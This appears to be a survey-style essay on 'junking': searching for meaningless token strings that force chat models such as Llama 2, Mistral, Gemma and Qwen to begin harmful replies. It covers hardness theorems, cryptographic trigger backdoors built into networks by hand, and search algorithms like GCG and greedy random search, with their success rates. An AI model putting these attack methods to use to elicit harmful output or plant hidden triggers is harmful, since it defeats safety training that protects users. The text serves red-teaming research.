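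The hardness proofs replace the softmax attention of language models with hardmax attention, in which a position takes information only from the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their hardness results also hold for softmax. Their upper bound for fixed-precision networks does cover softmax, because such a network cannot distinguish all long inputs. They show that any accepted input can be cut in the middle until it is at most exponentially long in the size of the network, and still be accepted.

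*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a still higher complexity for another idealised transformer, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost in a tie. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete when the input length is unlimited, even at fixed precision. Every method of deciding this therefore needs exponentially growing memory in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. The result also holds if each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in the models behind chatbots.

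The difficulty comes from extremely long inputs. In one example, the network accepts only sequences that count from 0000 to 1111 in binary, with a letter and a # sign after each number. At every # sign, the network uses attention to find the previous # sign and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted sequence has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in all. Each additional binary digit doubles the number of blocks but enlarges the network only a little.

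Many such counts in sequence form the rows of a large grid. The network compares a symbol with the one in the row above by attending to the most recent occurrence of the same number. The grid can record the steps of a computer with an exponentially large memory, and for a network of size polynomial in $n$, the shortest accepted sequence can have at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. At $n = 10$ that is more than $10^{308}$. Nobody could enter a prompt that long, so the EXPSPACE result has little bearing on junking with prompts of ordinary length. For ordinary lengths, the problem is in NP because a candidate can be checked by running the network.

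Small differences in how attention works greatly change how hard the search is. The encoders of Sälzer and colleagues, with fixed precision and repeating position signals, cannot look up the most recent match, and the search for an input need not go beyond exponential length. Even with the one-position attention of Bergsträßer and colleagues, the complexity drops to at most NEXPTIME if every layer attends only to earlier positions and picks the leftmost in a tie.

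The EXPSPACE result also doesn't carry over automatically to softmax attention. Transformers with softmax attention and fixed precision can do no more than those with one-position attention, and a problem that is hard for a larger class may be easier for a smaller one. But Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers without position signals if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

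*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) has a result much closer to the junking problem. ("Hard prompt" is a common name for a token prompt, and "hard" doesn't mean difficult here.) The problem is to decide, given a transformer, a set of input-output pairs and a required loss, whether some token prompt of polynomial length achieves that loss. This is NP-complete, even with a single pair. In that case, the output corresponds to the target, and the input is text that stays in place whatever prompt the searcher tries, much like a chat template. Minimising the loss is NP-hard as well. But the transformer is part of the problem instance, so a method has to work for every possible setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would produce.

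These results concern outputs or losses that one pass through the network can determine, but a chatbot's reply takes many passes. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a recent proof by Hongjian Jiang and others that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough steps. Therefore, no program can decide for every such model and prompt whether the reply ever ends. Real services avoid this problem by limiting the length of replies.

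### Triggers that inspection does not reveal

NP-hardness implies, if P ≠ NP, that every fast method fails on some networks. It doesn't provide a way of generating networks on which fast methods nearly always fail. For that, cryptographers use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the definition given by *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024), $f$ is one-way if every polynomial-time algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

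$$\Pr_x\big[f(\mathcal{A}(f(x))) = f(x)\big] < n^{-c}$$

for every constant $c > 0$ and all sufficiently large $n$. Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits. The algorithm sees only $f(x)$ and succeeds if it finds $x$ or any other input with the same value.

Multiplying two large random primes is thought to be hard to reverse. Suppose a toy network reads two whole numbers greater than 1 and replies "Hello" unless their product is 10,403, in which case it replies with junk. Anyone can read the product in the weights, but triggering the junk requires finding its factors, 101 and 103. This is easy for such a small number, but nobody has published a method that could factor the product of two random primes with more than 300 digits each in a practical amount of time on today's computers.

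The same construction works for any one-way function $f$. The builder picks a random $x^*$, computes $c = f(x^*)$ and makes a network that outputs junk only when $f(x) = c$. At least one junk input exists, namely $x^*$, and finding any junk input means inverting $f$. The 2024 paper proves that ReLU networks with polynomially many parameters can compute any one-way function, and a few more units can compare the result with $c$.

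This obstacle is stronger than a secret sequence that the searcher can only guess at by submitting inputs, because it remains even when the searcher can read every weight and compute every gradient. If a procedure using this information found a junk input in polynomial time, it would also invert $f$ in polynomial time, and $f$ would not be one-way. Someone who set a language model's weights by hand could, in principle, build such a trigger into it too.

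Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP might be true even if one-way functions don't exist. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, there is evidence that the hardness of one-way functions cannot be based on an NP-complete problem. Some one-way functions are NP-hard to invert in the worst case, according to the same survey, but cryptography needs hardness on random instances, which is difficult to derive from worst-case hardness.

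In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used this kind of hardness to defend a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as images. The attacker tries to alter an image slightly so that it gets the wrong label. Garg and colleagues start with any classifier vulnerable to this attack and attach a digital signature to each image. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the image if the signature is invalid.

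An attacker who alters the image now needs a signature for the altered version. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can try every possible signature and do at least as well as against the original classifier. A polynomial-time attacker can't push the error rate above the classifier's original rate, apart from a negligible chance of forging a signature. Garg and colleagues also built a classifier that cannot reject inputs. Its error rate is almost zero against polynomial-time attackers and about one half against attackers with unlimited computing power.

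Garg and colleagues' signature construction doesn't directly apply to junking. Each image comes with its own public key, which an error-correcting code spreads over so many bits that a small alteration cannot replace it. In junking, the searcher chooses the whole input, so they could create a new pair of keys and sign anything. Garg and colleagues first considered putting one fixed public key inside the classifier, which would prevent this. They dropped the idea because the learning algorithm would have to receive the key separately from the training examples, and because producing new examples would require the secret key. Neither problem arises when a person builds the network by hand.

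### When a fast attack is guaranteed

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that computational limits cannot protect a classifier if three assumptions hold, because a polynomial-time attack then always exists. The first is that the parts of an input are statistically independent. The second is that the size of an alteration is the number of parts changed, however much each one changes. The third is that the classifier is already wrong on some fixed share of ordinary inputs, such as one in a thousand.

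The attack goes through the input one part at a time. For each possible value of the current part, it estimates how often the classifier would be wrong if the remaining parts were random. If some value raises this estimate by at least a set amount, roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an input with $n$ parts, the attack chooses that value. Otherwise it keeps the existing value, unless that value lowers the estimate, in which case it substitutes one that does not. The attack works without access to the weights because it only queries the classifier and the true labels and draws random inputs.

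If $\mu$ is the initial share of errors and $\rho$ the desired share, the average number of changes is at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

For an input of a million parts, raising the error rate from 10 to 99 per cent takes at most about 46,000 changes, or less than 5 per cent of the input. For an input of 20 parts, the formula gives a limit of 206 changes, which is more than the number of parts, so the theorem is informative only for long inputs.

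The theorem does not cover the signed images of Garg and colleagues, because each signature depends on its image. Random token strings satisfy the independence assumption perfectly, unlike readable text, in which each word depends on its neighbours. One could apply the attack to junk prompts by treating "the model produces the target" as the error.

The theorem's bound on the running time grows with a power of $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the initial share of errors, here the fraction of random prompts that already produce the target. If that share were one in ten, about ten random attempts would find such a prompt, and nobody would need the attack. If only one 20-token sequence works, $\mu$ is about $10^{-94}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. The theorem is therefore consistent with the toy network, where almost no random input triggers the junk. It is more relevant to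 someone who will accept any junk output, if a noticeable share of random prompts already causes it.

### From some networks to trained models

None of these hardness results covers the models that people train. Their proofs choose the weights so that the network encodes a formula, a tiling puzzle or a cryptographic function. Trained models might never have such weights, and a searcher would then never meet the hard cases. That possibility is consistent with Reluplex's success on the aircraft networks and with Rando and Vaiter's simple search, which often worked on real models.

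The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but a trained model has one fixed size. With a fixed target and a maximum prompt length, there is a single correct answer, and a program that just prints it takes almost no time. Complexity theory doesn't count the difficulty of finding that program. A meaningful theorem about trained models would need a family of them, with growing size and prompt length, and a description of how training sets their weights. It would then have to show that search fails for most models in the family, not just the worst one.

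*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) studies how hard it typically is to find two inputs that give the same output in a network with random weights. It treats this as a problem with random constraints and draws on statistical physics, where researchers have linked the difficulty of solving random logical formulas to the geometry of their solutions. The paper proposes some of these networks as candidates for cryptographic use, which suggests that search can be hard even in networks that nobody designed to be hard. This hardness may not carry over to junking a trained model, because junking requires a particular output, while a collision can have any output, and because training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data.

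It is unclear whether training ever produces the constructions in the proofs. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their result requires networks that encode very large counters. They leave open whether transformers can learn such compact solutions and describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They also suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode these counters, since deciding what inputs those accept might be easier. Training might not produce the toy network either. It behaves normally on practically every example, so ordinary training data would create no pressure to develop the trigger.

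A proof that search is hard for trained models would also need an unproven assumption. Checking a proposed prompt takes one run of the model, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time search would exist for every family of models, as long as prompt length grows polynomially. Garg and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. If inputs are easy to sample and harmful alterations exist more often than fast attackers can find them, then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions, but no fast algorithm can find those solutions.

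There is no general proof that search is easy for trained models either. Exact methods have made less progress on transformers than on simpler networks, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that little work has been done on verifying them. Successful searches settle the question only for the models and targets tested.

A capable model could be given a cryptographic trigger without any change to its weights. Suppose it can multiply long numbers reliably by writing out the steps, and a system prompt tells it to say "Goodbye" only to a user who supplies the two prime factors of a given 600-digit number. To trigger the response as intended, a user would have to factor the number, which is presumably infeasible. But some meaningless string might make the model say "Goodbye" without any multiplication. The toy network has no such shortcut because its builder specified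 what it does on every input. Nobody has a comparable specification of a trained language model, and a hardness proof would need one, or at least some way to rule out every shortcut.

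## The junking experiment: searching for meaningless text that forces a chosen reply

The hardness theorems cover every possible network, so they don't show how hard the search is on the models people train. Rando and Vaiter searched four open chat models for strings of 100 tokens that make the model begin a harmful reply. They used about the simplest search program that could work. The search succeeded for 52 to 90 per cent of the targets, depending on the model.

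### No small steps

An attack on an image can lower the loss gradually. A program computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly and repeats. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this method on chat models that accept images as well as text. Every attempt on every model they tested produced toxic text within 500 steps. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to a text model called Vicuna. When Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna with up to 30 tokens of text instead, the better of their two search programs succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

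Text cannot be changed gradually in this way, and replacing a single token can change the loss by a large amount. There are also too many prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens, or about $10^{450}$.

As the imaginary models that answer "Hello" or "Goodbye" illustrate, how much this number matters depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss were a sum with one term for each position:

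$$F(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{100}(x_{100})$$

A program could then find the best of all $10^{450}$ prompts in at most 3.2 million evaluations of the loss, by trying each of the 32,000 tokens at each of the 100 positions. If the loss were instead the same for every prompt except one, only exhaustive search would be certain to find that prompt.

Trained models lie between these extremes. Their attention layers mix information between positions, so the effect of one token depends on the others, and a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck. Suppose a prompt has two positions, each holding A or B, and the loss is 5 for AA, 7 for AB, 6 for BA and 1 for BB. If the search starts at AA and accepts only improvements, it never reaches BB, because changing either token alone raises the loss.

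Choosing the opening of the reply in advance reduces the computation the search needs. Because all the target tokens are known, a single pass through the network gives the loss for the whole opening. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program looking for any harmful reply would first have to generate each reply token by token.

### Random replacements, one position at a time

Rando and Vaiter's method, which they call greedy random search, starts from a string of 100 exclamation marks, which contains no hint about the target. At the first position, the program draws five tokens at random from the vocabulary and computes the loss with each in place. It keeps the best of the five only if the loss is lower than that of the current string. It then moves to the next position, and after the last one it returns to the first.

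The loss can therefore never rise. The program needs no gradients and no access to the model's weights, only the loss of each candidate.

Each search was limited to 100,000 function evaluations. With five evaluations per step, that allows 20,000 steps, or 200 passes over the string. Each position therefore gets $200 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ random tokens, which is about 3 per cent of a 32,000-token vocabulary but only 0.4 per cent of Gemma 7B's vocabulary of about 256,000.

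Such a small sample can be enough because the search doesn't have to find the best token for each position. If the rest of the string stayed fixed, 1,000 draws would almost certainly include a token from the best 1 per cent of the vocabulary, and would have a 63 per cent chance of including one from the best 0.1 per cent. In practice the rest of the string keeps changing, so a token that the program rejects on an early pass might have helped on a later one.

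The budget is too small to show that a search is stuck. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a string of 100 tokens has about 3.2 million neighbours that differ from it in one token. Checking them all would take 32 times the budget.

### Letting gradients propose the replacements

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a more elaborate program, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Researchers mostly use it for suffix attacks, in which an optimised string follows a readable request. GCG needs access to the model's weights because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try.

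Suppose position $i$ currently holds token $a$, with embedding $e_a$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with token $b$ is

$$\Delta F \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

Once the program has the gradients, it can compute this estimate for every token at every position without running the network again. But the estimate is reliable only for small moves, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist the most promising tokens for each position, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. It then builds a batch of candidate strings, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist. It computes the true loss of every candidate and moves to the best one, even if that candidate is worse than the current string, so it can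 escape some dead ends where greedy random search would get stuck.

Researchers disagree about how much the gradients help. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe searches over tokens as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". (The first author is Javier Rando, while Marco Rando wrote the junking paper with Vaiter.)

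Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) found some support for this view in *TROPT*. They compared 14 search programs on suffix attacks against four newer models, gave each program the same limit on computation, and ranked the programs by the loss they reached. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. A variant that samples its candidates slightly differently did better, with about 3. Replacing the gradient in that variant with random numbers worsened its rank to about 5, which is not significantly worse than GCG. A program without gradients can therefore match GCG, although gradients clearly helped the variant.

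*Claudini* (2026) reports a much larger gap between GCG and random search on a task closer to junking. Each method had to find a 15-token input, which made up the user's whole message, that would force the model to produce ten random tokens. With equal computation, the average loss over five models was 4.43 for GCG and 12.33 for random search. Three of the five were Llama 2, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5, which Rando and Vaiter also studied. Even GCG was usually far from success, since an input with a loss of 4.43 gives the target a probability of at most about 1 per cent.

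Gradients may matter more when there is no readable request to build on, but the two comparisons don't establish this because they also used different targets, input lengths and gradient-free search programs. Rando and Vaiter did not run GCG on their task. If the gap in *Claudini* carries over to readable targets and longer strings, GCG would have found junk strings for more of the targets, or found them sooner.

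### Results on four models

The four models were Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The 50 targets came from AdvBench, a widely used collection that pairs harmful requests with the opening words of a compliant reply. Rando and Vaiter used only the openings and never gave the models the requests.

Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the target model's replies to the successive strings in each search. It scored each reply from 1 to 10, separately for harmfulness and for how well the reply fitted the target opening. A search counted as a success only if some reply scored 10 on both.

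| Model | Success rate | Targets out of 50 | Mean evaluations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.52 | 26 | 49,182 | 34,573 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.62 | 31 | 33,536 | 33,548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 | 32 | 38,229 | 32,729 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 45 | 18,272 | 28,374 |

The reported mean numbers of evaluations seem to cover only the successful searches. For Llama 2, 19 failed searches of 100,000 evaluations each would alone bring the average over all 50 targets to 38,000, above the reported mean. Someone who doesn't know in advance which targets will work also has to run the searches that fail. If every failed search used its whole budget and every successful one stopped at its first success, the average number of evaluations per success, including failed searches, was about 141,000 for Gemma, 95,000 for Llama 2 and Qwen, and 29,000 for Mistral.

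The standard deviations are very large. Mistral's is well above its mean, and since no search can take fewer than zero evaluations, many searches must have succeeded quickly and a few very slowly. Rando and Vaiter infer that the difficulty depends on the target. Luck in the random draws could also account for part of the spread. Repeating the search several times for each target would separate the two effects.

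The success rates are fairly uncertain because there were only 50 targets. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 39 to 65 per cent for Gemma and about 79 to 96 per cent for Mistral. Mistral was therefore clearly easier to junk than the others, but Llama 2 and Qwen differ by a single target, and even Gemma's lower rate could be due to chance.

The average loss, one of two other measures that don't depend on the judge, fell close to zero within about 10,000 steps on every model. However, Rando and Vaiter divide each loss by its starting value, which can make a failure look like a near success. A loss that starts at 60 and falls to 5 per cent of that is still 3, which gives the target a probability of only 5 per cent.

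The edit distance, which is easier to interpret, counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the opening of the model's reply into the target. The median distance for the final strings was near zero on all four models, so a typical search ended with a string that made the model reproduce the target almost letter for letter. More searches ended far from the target on Gemma than on the other models.

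### Why the strings were 100 tokens long

Suffix attacks typically use about 20 optimised tokens. Rando and Vaiter tried lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 and chose 100, which gave the lowest median edit distance.

Rando and Vaiter suggest that junk strings need extra tokens to make up for their missing meaning. A shortage of short prompts can't explain this need, since there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. In a suffix attack, the readable request already sets the subject, so an opening that answers it may be fairly probable before the search begins. The suffix then mainly has to make compliance more likely than refusal. The search for a junk string starts from exclamation marks, so the string also has to make the words of one particular subject probable.

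A longer string also gives the search more places to find an improvement. At each step, Rando and Vaiter recorded the loss of the best of the five replacements, whether or not the program accepted it. This loss stayed close to the lowest found so far. They conclude that the effect is spread over many positions, with no single token dominating, which would make the loss more like the sum with one term per position.

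That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement is weak evidence for it, because the best of five replacements may be much less damaging than a typical one. Even if half of all replacements did serious damage, all five would do so in only one step out of 32. A better test would replace each token of a finished string in turn and record the average effect.

With a fixed number of evaluations, longer strings also get fewer draws per position. The tests of different lengths used 50,000 evaluations per search, which allows 2,500 draws per position for a string of 20 tokens, 500 for 100 and 250 for 200. At 200 tokens, the median loss was slightly lower than at 100, but the edit distance was worse for Gemma and Qwen. The best length therefore probably depends on the number of evaluations. A better search program might well find junk strings much shorter than 100 tokens.

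### Is junking harder than an attack with readable text?

Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder than standard attacks. They compare their results with an earlier study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which also used random search. They say the earlier study reached a 100 per cent success rate on the same targets and models with far fewer evaluations.

The two experiments differ in much more than the presence of readable text. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed each request in a long handwritten template designed to discourage refusals. According to *Claudini*, their search scored only the first token of the reply and started from strings prepared for each model. Rando and Vaiter scored the whole opening of the reply and started from exclamation marks. Forcing one token is easier than forcing ten or twenty, and a good starting string reduces the number of evaluations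 needed, so both differences would make junking look harder even if meaning had no effect.

The template may also account for most of the attack's success. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the attack on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, and found that it succeeded chiefly because of the handwritten text and that the search contributed little. This fits Rando and Vaiter's view that meaning is very helpful to an attacker. But it also means that their comparison is largely between a search and a well-written prompt, so it provides much less evidence about whether searching for a junk string is harder than searching for a suffix.

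Under Rando and Vaiter's mathematical definition, junking has at least as many solutions as finding a suffix for a request. Their formula minimises the loss over all prompts of 100 tokens, including readable ones, so it also covers any request and suffix that fit into 100 tokens and force the target. Excluding readable prompts would remove these solutions, but the search never came near them. Any extra difficulty in the experiment therefore comes from having to start without the request.

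A complete junking search seems to take about as much computation as an ordinary suffix attack with GCG, or less. *Claudini* estimates that one pass through a network takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and about 135 tokens of string, template and target, that is $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ operations per evaluation, or $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ for the whole budget of 100,000 evaluations. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each of their suffix attacks $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which they describe as roughly what one original GCG run takes on their models. Those models are larger, so the comparison is rough.

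A fair test would use the same models, targets, search program, number of free tokens, budget and judge, and change only whether a plain request comes before the string. Rando and Vaiter acknowledge that adapting suffix attacks to their task would be a valuable comparison, but leave it to future work. No follow-up seems to have appeared between May and early October 2026. Readable text probably makes a search easier, but nobody has measured by how much.

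### How easy is "easily recoverable"?

Rando and Vaiter also describe the strings as "easily recoverable". That is fair for Mistral, where the search succeeded for 45 of 50 targets, but less so for Gemma, where it failed for 24. How easy the strings are to recover also depends on what counts as a success and what the searcher has access to.

The success rate counts the best reply from each search, even if the final string didn't produce it. This is reasonable for showing that a harmful reply is within reach, since one working string is enough, but it doesn't measure how often the search solved the junking problem. A string can force the target opening exactly and still fail because the model refuses in the next sentence. An earlier string may lead the model to start with a slightly different opening and then give a harmful answer, which the judge can count as a success.

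Taking the best of many replies also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, so the success rate can be unreliable even if the error rate per reply is low. Suppose the judge wrongly gives full marks to one reply in 1,000, and a search produces 500 different replies. If the mistakes were independent, at least one would occur in 39 per cent of searches. The real figure would probably be lower because successive replies in a search are often similar, and requiring 10 on both scores should make mistakes rarer.

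Javier Rando and colleagues argue that such judges still fall short of human judgement. Many set-ups count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing useful, and an unusual output may fool the judge. The coherence score helps with one version of this problem, because a harmful-looking reply unrelated to the target shouldn't receive full marks.

The evaluation counts also leave out some of the work, because they include only computations of the loss. To find the best reply, a searcher also has to generate full replies during the search and run the judge on them. Checking replies only when the loss is already low would avoid most of this extra work, but might miss some of the successes in the table.

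The search also needs the probability of every target token, and the program enters tokens by their vocabulary numbers. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access, but a user typing into a commercial chatbot usually doesn't. Rando and Vaiter see junking as a way to test whether models contain what they call natural backdoors. They do not present it as a realistic threat, partly because the strings look so improbable that a simple filter could catch them.

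It is also unclear whether the results apply to current models. Developers released all four models in 2023 and 2024, and the largest models today are far bigger and have much more elaborate safety training. Rando and Vaiter say that limited computing power kept them from testing larger models. Newer models might be harder to junk. Javier Rando and colleagues note that many people in the field see newer models as harder to attack, and they accept that this may be generally true. But they warn that existing attacks are so weak that it is hard to tell how much progress there has been against the worst inputs.

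### When a search finds nothing

The 24 failed searches on Gemma could mean that no suitable strings exist for those targets, or that they exist but greedy random search didn't find them. To tell such explanations apart, Carlini and colleagues adapted a method, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2022, of testing a search program on problems with known solutions.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, which is small enough to run a very large number of times. They placed up to a million different token sequences before a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded what the model produced after the text each time. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers chose the rarest continuation they had seen as the target and set the difficulty so that about one sequence in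 a million produced it.

Every test therefore had a solution that brute force had already found. Two established search programs solved few of the same tests. ARCA, which uses gradients to help replace tokens one position at a time, solved 11.1 per cent. GBDA, which optimises continuous values and later turns them back into tokens, solved 3.1 per cent.

Longer strings helped, as they did for Rando and Vaiter. With ten times as many tokens to choose, ARCA's success rate rose to 30.6 per cent and GBDA's to 9.5 per cent. Both programs still failed on most of the tests, although trying about a million random sequences would have solved a typical one.

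The same two programs had also done badly against Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search program might succeed against models like it, rather than concluding that safety training had made it robust. GCG appeared a month later. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, it came from subtle changes to an earlier program, yet it became a landmark demonstration of how brittle safety training is. These small changes to the search made the models appear much less robust.

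The same caution applies to Gemma's lower success rate. Rando and Vaiter suggest that Gemma may have stronger safety training or fewer accessible natural backdoors. But its vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, so the same budget covers a much smaller share of the possible replacements. Qwen's vocabulary is also several times larger than Llama 2's, yet the two models had nearly the same success rate, so vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation. Running the search on Gemma with a larger budget, or with only a random eighth of its vocabulary, would help show how much vocabulary size matters.

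Junking could be tested in a similar way, using targets with known solutions. One could feed a model many random strings of 100 tokens, record the openings of its replies and choose some of the rarest as targets. Every target would then have at least one junk string that produces it, so any failure to find one would be due to the search. The test would estimate how often greedy random search misses a string that exists. The estimate might not apply to harmful openings, which safety training has made improbable and which random strings may almost never produce.

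Junking is better suited to this kind of measurement than most attacks on language models. Javier Rando and colleagues argue that research on such attacks has become hard to evaluate because "harmful" has no formal definition, attackers may use any input, and companies change their models without notice. They recommend that scientific work focus on narrower, precisely defined problems. Forcing an exact opening from a fixed open model under greedy decoding is such a problem, and anyone with the model can check a proposed string by running it once. Using the judge reintroduces the vague notion of harm, so the share of openings that a search forces exactly would be a better way to compare models and search programs.

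## What makes a target text easier or harder to force

Cherepanova and Zou counted exact matches in 2024, two years before the junking experiment. They searched for a 20-token junk prompt for each of 800 target texts: 200 opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, 200 first sentences of corporate emails and 200 harmful statements from AdvBench, such as threats. (Rando and Vaiter used a different part of AdvBench.)

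They tested every target on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and two sizes of Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. For each target, their search program, GCG, ran for 1,000 steps and tried 256 candidates at each step. These 256,000 function evaluations are about two and a half times Rando and Vaiter's limit, and took about half an hour on one data-centre processor. The table gives the share of targets that appeared word for word in the reply.

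| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

With 200 targets per cell, each figure is uncertain by up to 7 percentage points either way. The harmful statements were the easiest to force on every model, followed by the Wikipedia sentences. Vicuna was easier to force than Llama 2, which Cherepanova and Zou tentatively attribute to Vicuna's extensive training to be helpful. Model size had no consistent effect, since the larger Llama 2 was harder to force than the smaller one but the two Vicuna models were about equal.

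These rates also depend on the search program. On Llama 2 7B, GCG forced 40 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences, while AutoPrompt, an older program, forced 15 per cent.

### Length of the target and of the prompt

Short targets are much easier to force. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71 per cent on Llama 2 7B. For targets longer than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on Vicuna and less than 10 per cent on Llama 2.

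Some decline with length is inevitable, because a prompt that forces a long text also has to force its opening. But the success rates fell faster than they would if every token were equally likely to go wrong. In that case, a 71 per cent success rate for 10 tokens would imply $0.71^3$, or 36 per cent, for 30 tokens. The same calculation gives 75 per cent for Vicuna.

Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a junk prompt mainly influences the first tokens of the reply, while later tokens depend on the text before them. This makes a target easier to force when the rest of the sentence is predictable, but not when it contains an arbitrary detail. In one failed attempt, the target sentence included the name of the pop group behind a Russian album. Vicuna reproduced the first ten words and then named a different band.

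The prompt may also be too short to specify a long target. With 30 prompt tokens instead of 20, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 40 to 67 per cent for Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 per cent for headlines.

Extra suffix tokens seem to matter less when the goal is vaguer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes a search for suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens that make a small model, Gemma-2-2B, answer in German. Going beyond 20 tokens brought little gain. Any German answer counted as a success, whereas a target of an exact sentence fixes every output token.

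### How predictable the target is

Text with lower perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns a higher probability, should be easier to force. The averages for the four sources fit this idea, since Wikipedia sentences and harmful statements had the lowest perplexity and the highest success rates. But Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual texts. And with only four sources, there is a one in six chance that the two easiest would also be the two with the lowest perplexity, even if perplexity had no effect.

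Two further experiments give better evidence. Cherepanova and Zou ran the search on strings of random tokens, which have very high perplexity, and it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. They also compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On the same 60 sentences about Harry Potter, the search succeeded 66 per cent of the time against the original model and 36 per cent against the fine-tuned one. Because the targets were identical, their length and style cannot explain the gap, but the fine-tuning may have changed more than their perplexity.

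The average perplexity of the 60 sentences was 3.19 for the original model and 4.28 for the altered one. These figures are probably natural logarithms, since the paper elsewhere lists "perplexities" below 1, which are impossible. If so, the actual perplexity roughly tripled, from about 24 to 72.

Forcing one of these sentences doesn't show that the model remembers the books. Some of the 60 are wrong, including one in which Hermione's cat is white and named Snowy. In the books it is ginger and named Crookshanks.

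The choice of measure may explain the lack of a trend among individual texts. Perplexity is an average per token, but a prompt has to overcome the total loss. A 10-token target with a perplexity of 50 starts with a loss of $10 \ln 50$, or about 39. A 25-token target with a perplexity of 10 starts with $25 \ln 10$, or about 58, so it may be harder to force even though its tokens are more predictable on average. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector prompt removed about the same total loss from random words as from a book passage twice as long, which supports this explanation. It remains untested for junk prompts, because Cherepanova and Zou examined length and perplexity separately.

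### Harmful and harmless targets

Harmful statements were the easiest targets, even though safety training is supposed to make them harder to elicit. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the training may not extend to inputs very unlike those used in it.

The success rates alone only weakly support this conclusion, because the sources differ in other ways. Cherepanova and Zou did not compare harmful and harmless texts of matching length and perplexity. Many of their Wikipedia sentences contain rare names, such as those of a genus of worms or a Ukrainian rower, and one wrong name makes the exact match fail.

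A more lenient measure also counted a reply as a success if a separate model rated it as nearly identical in meaning to the target. By this measure, the rates on Vicuna 7B were 83 per cent for harmful statements and 80 per cent for Wikipedia sentences. On Vicuna 13B, Wikipedia sentences had the higher rate, at 84 per cent to 80. The gap remained on Llama 2, at 60 to 51 per cent for the smaller model and 44 to 33 per cent for the larger.

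Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They compared the junk prompts with a readable prompt that contained the target sentence and asked the model to repeat it. The table shows the average loss per target token on Llama 2.

| Model and prompt | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, junk | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| 7B, readable | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
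| 13B, junk | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| 13B, readable | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 2.19 |

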